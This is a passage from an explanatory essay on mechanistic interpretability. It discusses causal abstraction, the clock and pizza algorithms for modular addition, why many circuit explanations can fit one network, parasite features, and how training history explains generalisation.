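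The search can also find a match where the network has learned nothing. In networks with random weights, it failed to raise accuracy above chance when the hidden layers were small, but succeeded when they were very large. The scores for the trained pairs network are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same interventions used to fit the rotation. The gap between 1.00 and the 0.50 for rival algorithms is much harder to attribute to luck.

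### How much translation is too much

Allowing rotations raises the question of whether to allow stranger translations too. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never compares the third object with the fourth, but its two results are enough to recover whether the second pair matches, so a translation turns this circuit into the obvious algorithm. The interventions become awkward, though, because setting "the first pair matches" to true requires fixing one variable and rewiring another so that it depends only on the last two objects.

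Many people would say that this circuit solves the task in a different way. A theorem shows that if there are no limits on how a network may be translated into an algorithm, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that does the task. Saying that a network carries out a particular algorithm then means almost nothing.

Geiger, Harding and Icard still accept the circuit as a case of implementation, since we can use the translation to control it. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. It would be hard to ask for more than such a claim if we cared only about one fixed table of inputs and outputs, but we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she compares within each pair, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart.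 If she fails, we conclude that she learned something narrower.

An algorithm helps with such predictions only if new inputs reach the same variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is more likely when the translation is close to how the network works, which gives some reason to prefer rotations and other linear maps. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. In one variant, the task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

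I think this is the right place for the restriction, but linear maps can't cover every case. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found "onion" representations, where the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its length gives the position. A rotation can't separate the symbol from the position. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus on which of several related definitions of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter one, which requires the individual mechanisms of the two models to correspond, as well as their responses to interventions.

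### Adding numbers on a circle

In the work described so far, researchers looked for an algorithm they already had in mind. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead started from the weights and found an algorithm that few people would have proposed.

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Modular addition works like this with any number in place of twelve. Nanda and colleagues used 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after a long spell of mere memorising it answered nearly all the others correctly too. The algorithm they found places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. Then:

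1. The network turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

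The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but with k = 1 the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer totals 5 and its neighbour about −2.

Several findings supported this explanation. The numbers that encode the inputs consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that turn the MLP's activations into scores were, to within 0.55%, a combination of ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers projected the activations onto those directions, they got cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. 433 of the 512 MLP units closely followed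 a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

That evidence is observational, so the team also intervened on the network. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously hurt performance, whereas removing all frequencies other than those five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output made the network perform worse than random guessing.

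This is about as complete as explanations of trained networks get. Unlike the explanation of the circuit for choosing between Mary and John, it includes the arithmetic in the MLP. It still does not match the network exactly. The formula alone performs better than the network, and it leaves out some of the network's activity, including 79 units that fit no simple formula.

### The clock and the pizza

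Nanda and colleagues' algorithm soon became known as the "clock". Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a rival algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They noticed that the clock has to multiply, since cos(wa)cos(wb) is a product. Attention can multiply because it weights one quantity by another. They therefore trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention fixed so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. These networks also reached perfect accuracy.

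The networks added two numbers by taking the midpoint between them on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies towards 3 o'clock. So does the midpoint of 2 and 4. For 8 and 10, which also add up to 6 on the clock, it lies towards 9 o'clock. Every pair with the sum 6 has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the disc into slices. A network can find the slice using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, without multiplying.

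The weak spot is the centre. The numbers 12 and 6 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 7. Both midpoints fall exactly in the middle of the clock, although the sums are 6 and 8. The formulas for the scores show the same thing:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%. With three circles, it was 91%.

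The extra factor can also be used to tell the algorithms apart when every answer is right. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues' measure of "distance irrelevance" is near 0 if the distance accounts for all the variation in that score and near 1 if it accounts for none. It was 0.17 for their typical pizza network and 0.85 for their typical clock. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%. As Zhong and colleagues increased the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention.

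Those two algorithms leave many networks unexplained, even on this small task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, say that the contrast between "clock" and "pizza" networks is an illusion. They compared hundreds of trained networks, looking at all the units that share a frequency as a group, just before the ReLU. The clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, had the same disc of midpoints as the pizza networks. In both kinds, the units were most active when a and b were close together,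 which was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. They conclude that the textbook clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The activations in those networks form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. But flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc, so they count both shapes as versions of one solution.

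*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a good fit to one algorithm's formulas is weak evidence that a network uses that algorithm. On artificial data, the clock's formulas account for 81% of the variation in pure pizza scores, and vice versa. The paper's own networks, which add modulo 31, had a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976, well toward the clock end of the scale. That makes a pizza very unlikely, but the measure can't confirm a clock, because torus networks also lack the pizza's dependence on distance.

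*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all these networks carry out a single abstract algorithm, which approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves.

I think whether clock and pizza networks carry out one algorithm or two depends on which variables the algorithm must contain. If it needs only the two inputs and their sum, each as an angle, both kinds of network may qualify. If it also needs a variable for the distance between the inputs, a true clock does not qualify. Causal abstraction permits both descriptions, one coarser than the other, just as "sort the list" covers many sorting methods. The finding about the disc still matters at any level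 of description, because it corrects a claim about what the intermediate activations in the clock networks are.

### Algorithms in language models

Larger networks that do more than add can also use circles for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that climbs as it circles, and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. In one of them, a run of MLPs in the middle layers builds the helix for a + b, and later MLPs read the answer from it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

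People's first guess about the algorithm can still be wrong. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary base-ten addition, rather than by stepping round a circle of twelve as one might expect. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 14, which the model then has to convert to February. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 units in one layer to do this addition for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. An account of how the model handles months therefore partly explains how it handles hours, which is the kind of generalisation that Geiger, Harding and Icard want from an algorithm.

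Researchers have extended alignment search to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca, using a version that learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used it to study how models keep track of people's pronouns. In all these cases the researchers had a narrow task and could write down a candidate algorithm in advance.

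Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without first specifying a candidate algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task. If the two models work in the same way, a variant's activations should resemble the other model's about as often as they resemble those of the original model it was made from, giving a score close to 1.

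They first checked this on transformers built by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, some by sorting the numbers and others by counting them. Pairs of sorting designs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of one sorting and one counting design scored 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with one another and Pythia models averaged 0.92, while pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, so two language models that both answer "Mary" may well get there by different steps.

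A language model's basic job is to predict the next word of any text. Sun and Toneva point out that it is hard to write down a symbolic algorithm for this from end to end, and that a search for the circuit may return the whole model. They suggest dividing the job into parts. In GPT-2, predicting the full stop at the end of a sentence, or a closing bracket, resembled the way the model identifies parts of speech more than its predictions in general did. This was not true of predicting articles and prepositions. The method indicates which predictions might be explained together, but it does not give the steps behind any of them.

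## Why many different explanations can fit the same network

Even if an algorithm matches a network on every intervention researchers try, this isn't good evidence that the network carries out that algorithm unless rival algorithms would have failed to match it. Philosophers encountered this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object runs every program of a simple kind. One such program is the cycle of a traffic light, from green to amber to red and back to green. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states, no two exactly alike. If we call its state in the first minute "green", in the second "amber", in the third "red" and in the fourth "green" again, the rock has gone through the traffic light's cycle. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind his back has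 so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they are right, we learn nothing about an object from the fact that it runs a program.

The usual reply is that the labels were too easy to assign. They record only what the rock did, whereas a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if a pedestrian had pressed a button. David Chalmers added that the states of most programs have several components, so the object needs separate parts that correspond to them and affect one another in the right way. Causal abstraction imposes both requirements, since it pairs an algorithm's variables with parts of a network and compares the two under interventions. Even under this strict test, more than one algorithm can fit the same network.

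### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The theorem that any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, if nothing limits the alignment map, comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Its proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activations.
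- For each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would lead the network to give it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem therefore shows that interventions cannot single out one algorithm among all those that give the right answers, not that a network that adds is also subtracting.

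The pairs task shows why different algorithms can fit the same network. Suppose a trained network gives every input a distinct activation vector. An unrestricted map can replace these vectors with arbitrary codes, say (17, 17) for the base input (1, 1, 0, 0) and (23, 23) for the source input (1, 0, 0, 0). Either number is enough to identify the input, so a lookup table can turn the first number into the value of whatever variable the algorithm computes. Copying the source's first number into the base's code gives (23, 17). No input has this code, so the map can assign it to any spare activation vector. If the algorithm compares the first object with the second, the answer should change to "different", and one map assigns the code to activations that produce "different". If the algorithm compares the first object with the third, the answer should stay "same", and another map assigns the code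 to activations that produce "same". Both maps get this intervention right, and there are always enough spare vectors to get every other intervention right too.

The hand-built network for the pairs task escapes this result because its first hidden layer breaks the second assumption.

Here the map itself computes the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. It requires perfect knowledge of the network and leaves open whether anyone could find such a map from limited data, so they trained maps of increasing power. The simplest left the units as they were, others rotated the activations, and the most powerful were small reversible neural networks. On a network trained for the pairs task, rotations matched the obvious algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the network makes its comparisons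 early. With the most powerful maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the best map had an interchange-intervention accuracy of more than 80%.

Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was again to choose between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time ("A and B … A gave it to B") or in reverse ("A and B … B gave it to A"). Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, but the powerful maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Those models had not been trained, so the score can't be evidence of what a model has learned.

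The team also followed the largest model through training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance improved. Knowing how simple a map can be and still succeed thus seems to provide information that the score alone doesn't.

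Nobody has a principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers who use simple maps may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated form, and those who use powerful maps find variables that aren't there. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never resolved it.

In practice "any algorithm" is too strong. The pairs-task algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% under every kind of map. Reversible networks learned the maps for the other algorithms, so Geiger, Harding and Icard's remark that such networks could not learn the required maps holds only for this one. They take such failures as a sign of how contrived the maps are. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the first object's identity seemed to be present in the activations.

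### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Competing explanations also arise without strange maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee identifiability, meaning that only one explanation meets those standards. They used networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation.

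Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" or "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logical operation. A unit can have more than one reading. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as "true", but "A and B" if only values above 1.5 count. A reading of a whole circuit has to fit together from one layer to the next, but each circuit still had about 536 readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

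They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that could hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These figures leave out networks for which the search found nothing, and the circuit figures are underestimates because the team could not feasibly check the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

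Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. The team had expected this, since a busier network has fewer parts to spare. The result offers some hope that language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, also admit fewer explanations. However, a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones still had many. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, and each of these gives a different circuit for the whole classifier when joined to the earlier layers.

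The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if one merely includes an extra connection that does nothing. It is tempting to keep only the smallest circuit, but this often leaves a tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

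A alone reproduces the output, and so does B alone. Both are as small as possible, and nothing favours one over the other.

Here, interventions on single units distinguish the circuits. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the real output at 1 because B is still on, but the circuit that contains only A predicts 0. The circuit that contains only B is wrong when the input is 0 and A is set to 1. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly under every such intervention. Interventions don't always distinguish between explanations, though, since the XOR mappings passed every interchange intervention.

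### Rival accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Different teams have also explained similar networks differently. One disputed case is a generalisation of modular addition, in which a network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the equivalent single shuffle.

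Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the two matrices and find the shuffle that best fits the product. This extends the clock algorithm, because a rotation of the clock face can also be written as a matrix, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same kind of task and concluded that the networks work with sets of shuffles instead. One set contains every shuffle that moves the top card to third place. If the first shuffle belongs to that set and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth place, and enough facts like this determine the answer.

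Both teams had evidence from inside the networks. A unit that responds to one of these sets can also be described simply in terms of matrices, so measurements that fit one account tend to fit the other. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later found structure that both accounts had missed. They used their own account to prove a minimum accuracy for many of the networks, and could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. So at least some of the disagreement came from incomplete explanations, and further work reduced it. No similar work has reduced the disagreement over XOR, where the rival explanations fit the data perfectly.

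*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) mentions a call for auditing standards that followed a dispute of this kind. Two papers had reached conflicting conclusions, and a third found that both were partly correct and hard to compare.

### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, but there is a general reason to expect many. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour, and traces this to superposition. Each connection in a model adds something to the final scores, and with enough connections, different sets of them will add up to nearly the same total, much as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both make 5. The totals don't have to be equal, because if the right answer scores well above the alternatives, a small difference won't change which one the model gives.

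*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports experimental evidence that circuits are not unique, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It compares this to what biologists call degeneracy, where structurally different parts perform the same function. It is not yet known whether circuits made of features have the same problem.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a common kind of demonstration. Researchers at Goodfire asked the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". After they removed 18 units, the model answered "Simba". This shows that the 18 units matter as a group, but not that each one does, or that removing other units couldn't have had the same effect.

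Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to Simba's uncle Scar. For each question, he selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Replacing 12 random units never had this effect. Because there were only 12 selected units, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. On the *Lion King* question, replacing four units was enough to produce the effect in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

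In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no units could each switch the preference. This happened much more often when the model's confidence was low, measured as the right answer's score minus the intermediate answer's. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. (A difference of 4 makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one.) Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and because the confident cases involved different questions.

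These subsets are less like the rival algorithms for XOR than they appear, because the effects of the units roughly add up, as when several people push a stalled car. If any four of them can move it, many different teams will do, but the same explanation covers every team. Each person contributes some force, and the car moves once the total is large enough. Unsure models may have had more alternatives because fewer units were enough, just as a car on level ground needs fewer people than one on a hill.

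An earlier experiment in the same study suggests that a model can depend on such a group of units without using it to tell one question from another. Yavuz chose 12 units in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from a different question changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the units carried information about any particular city.

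### Restricting the maps

The theorem no longer applies if only simple maps, such as rotations, are allowed. But such maps would miss variables like those in the "onion" representations. The restriction also would not have removed the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because their mappings only group units and divide up the units' activations.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about grammar. A language model should continue both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because the subject's gender doesn't affect whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the rest of the network.

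A simplified version needs just two activations. Let g be the useless unit, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n control the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when it is positive. Both sentences have a singular subject, so n is −1 in each. A linear map can replace g and n with two new coordinates:

p = g, q = n − g

For the man, p is −1 and q is 0. For the woman, p is 1. If we copy the woman's p into the man's sentence and leave q unchanged, n must equal g because q is still 0, so n rises from −1 to 1 and the verb becomes "are". The experiment appears to show that gender controls the number of the verb, but the map created that connection, since g never influences n in the model itself.

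Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates two groups of inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that linear maps can do this whenever the two groups are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

They then found parasites in real models. For Pythia 1B, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, without adding a useless unit. The other case is more worrying because researchers had taken the variable seriously. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for the carry when it adds two numbers. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a ten, because 7 and 4 make 11, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If the model uses such a variable, copying its value from the second sum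 to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find a variable that did this, but maps that could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions did.

Further tests counted against this explanation. Deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depends on them, unless other parts were compensating. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions could line up for genuine subject-verb agreement. The same method could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary way of adding would require.

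Parasitic matches are a separate problem from having too many explanations. Even if only one algorithm passed the test for a network, its match could be parasitic, so being the only one to pass wouldn't make it a true explanation.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem. They even see a benefit in its proof, which in effect gives a method for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. To choose among these algorithms, they ask which ones help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

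Predictions about new inputs can distinguish algorithms that give identical answers on all the data so far. For example, the rival that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth works only when there are two kinds of object. If the first pair is a square and a circle and the second pair is two stars, the obvious algorithm correctly answers "different", because only the second pair matches. The rival answers "same", because neither the square nor the circle matches a star.

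There is some evidence that this works for language models. The linear maps of Huang and colleagues helped predict behaviour even on task variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model succeeded when it processed the new input with an algorithm it already had. The maps that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained for the name task failed a test of this kind. They worked on new sentences, but not on sentences with names missing from their training data.

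The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that exposes the explanation's errors. The map for the carry in Llama worked on sums it had not been trained on, and only tests of a different kind showed what was wrong with it. Sometimes there are no new inputs to try. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 45,543 circuit readings get all four right. The explanations might disagree about how the network would behave if someone damaged it or trained it further, but that behavior is separate from its ability to compute XOR.

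### Several explanations for several purposes

Perhaps we should not expect a network to have only one explanation. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models, each suited to a different aim. The best way to divide up a network may then depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

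Some of the variety, such as feature splitting, may be harmless. Two methods may also describe the same thing in different coordinates. Suppose a network represents each concept with a block of several numbers, and two methods recover the same blocks in different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that interventions on a whole block keep their meaning as long as the change of coordinates never mixes one block with another. The numbers may move to new positions, provided researchers keep track of which concept each number belongs to.

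Mixing the blocks can destroy the meaning. Let x₁ and x₂ be two variables that are each 0 or 1, and replace them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂

The new pair contains exactly the same information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, and no single new variable represents x₁. Zaghw and colleagues proved that changes within blocks, together with moves of this harmless kind, form the largest class that is safe for every explanation built on the blocks. Any other change breaks at least one such explanation, although it may leave others intact. This suggests that whole blocks are better units for an explanation than the directions inside them, which fits the finding that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts often divide the same region differently.

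Pluralism can't account for the results of Méloux and colleagues as easily. They count two explanations as conflicting only if they share a purpose and a strategy for simplifying the network, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In their experiments the purpose is always to explain how a particular network computes XOR, so it doesn't help to say that one explanation suits engineers and another suits psychologists.

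They do consider the more pragmatic answer that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. For XOR, a table with four rows would also meet that standard. It predicts the outputs more simply than any of the readings, but it doesn't describe the inside of the network. Someone who wants to know what a particular unit does still gets conflicting answers from the readings.

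Describing the network in finer detail may resolve some of these conflicts. For example, if a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its inputs A and B are true, both "A or B" and "A and B" can be worked out from that count. If changing the activation from 1 to 2 affects the output, then "A or B" leaves out a distinction that the network uses. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it omits. It is unknown whether such requirements would leave only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

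Parasites, by contrast, are false whatever they are used for. An engineer who only wants to turn plural verbs on and off could use the gender parasite, but the claim that the model chooses verbs by gender would still be false. A parasite helps with intervention, but not with understanding or prediction, which Williams and colleagues also ask for.

*Explanation Multiplicity* finds that evidence from circuits changes with choices of analysis that are all defensible. The circuits it compares are not functionally interchangeable, unlike the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which physicists can switch between without losing anything. Two careful auditors could therefore examine the same model for the same reason and file accounts that disagree about how it works.

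## Explaining a network by how it was trained

A network has only one training history, even though several circuits may fit the finished network equally well. To explain a network by its history, researchers cite the data, the objective, the update rule and the random starting weights, and show why these led to this network and not another. For example, if the wolf classifier learned to detect snow because of its training photos, adding some photos of huskies in snow should have produced a different classifier. Researchers can test such a claim by training the network again with one thing changed, which biologists can rarely do for claims about evolution.

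### Gradient descent compared with natural selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Biologists say that its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive, not because the noise did. We might explain a network's parts in the same way and say that a curve detector is there because detecting curves lowered the loss. Gradient descent gives this explanation some support, because it raises a weight only if a slightly higher value would lower the loss. A weight's effect on the loss is therefore one of the causes of its present value, as the explanation requires.

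The comparison with natural selection fails in other ways. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, and the variations arise whether or not they are useful. Training changes a single network that does not compete or reproduce, and each step goes in a direction calculated from the loss. The philosopher Elliott Sober compared selection to a school that admits only children who can already read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. Gradient descent is more like teaching one child. It can explain why a particular network has a trait, which Sober thought natural selection could not do for an individual organism.

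A part can also survive training without ever having been useful. Some weights stay near their random starting values because changing them would hardly have affected the loss. The network that adds numbers on a circle encodes its inputs partly with a frequency that its later layers hardly use. To show that a part has a function in the biologist's sense, researchers have to find out how it affected the loss during training.

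Something closer to selection happens among those frequencies. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) treats the waves present in the random starting weights as species in an ecosystem, most of which die out. Waves with a large initial signal or a large initial gradient were more likely to survive, and changing a wave's starting signal changed its chances. "Fit" here means strong at the start. When the modulus is a prime number such as 113, any one frequency works as well for addition as any other, so only the network's history can explain why it uses 14 rather than 15.

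### Why networks that could memorise still generalise

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on photos with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on the real labels, did well on new photos. Memorising the labels and learning a general rule can both bring the training loss to zero, so the fact that training lowers the loss doesn't explain why the networks trained on real labels learned a general rule.

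The result was also a problem for some older theories, which guarantee good performance on new data only for models too inflexible to fit random labels. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that guarantees of this type may still be valid for networks that fit their training data exactly, but too loose to be informative.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the behaviour is neither peculiar to networks nor very puzzling. All it takes is a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. Wilson's example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, fitted with the loss

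L = misfit + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers cost more. Suppose γ is 2 and the data are the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both y = x and y = x³ pass through all three, but the first costs 2 and the second 8. The fitted curve therefore stays closer to the straight line. With enough powers available, the same model can still bend as much as it needs to, even to fit pure noise.

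A theorem makes the benefit of simplicity precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here R is the error rate on new examples, R̂ is the error rate on the n training examples, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes what the network computes. With 50,000 training photos, a δ of 0.05 and a K of 8,000 bits, the error rate on new photos can exceed the training error rate by at most 24 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs at least 166,000 bits, which makes the square root larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the older theories failed to do. Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of a compressed file of the network gives an upper limit. Wilson cites a guarantee, obtained this way, that a network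 with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos.

The theorem shows that a compressible network will generalise, but not why training should produce one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes this mainly to the way weights determine functions, and only secondarily to gradient descent. If far more settings of the weights give simple functions than complicated ones, almost any search that fits the data will probably end at a simple one. Wilson cites as striking support an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks did nearly as well on new data as ones trained in the normal way. On this view, most of the training history is unnecessary to the explanation, much as the path of a marble doesn't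 matter when we explain why it came to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

Wilson still considers it an open question why larger networks tend to end up more compressible than smaller ones. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) raises the more basic difficulty that a rule's simplicity depends on where the learner starts. "Bright ground means wolf" is a short rule for a classifier that receives features from an image network, but a long one in terms of raw pixels. A simple rule may also be wrong. The theorem covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, and the snow rule does very well on such photos. A preference for simplicity can therefore explain why networks learn shortcuts as well as why they succeed.

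### Grokking: from memorising to a general solution

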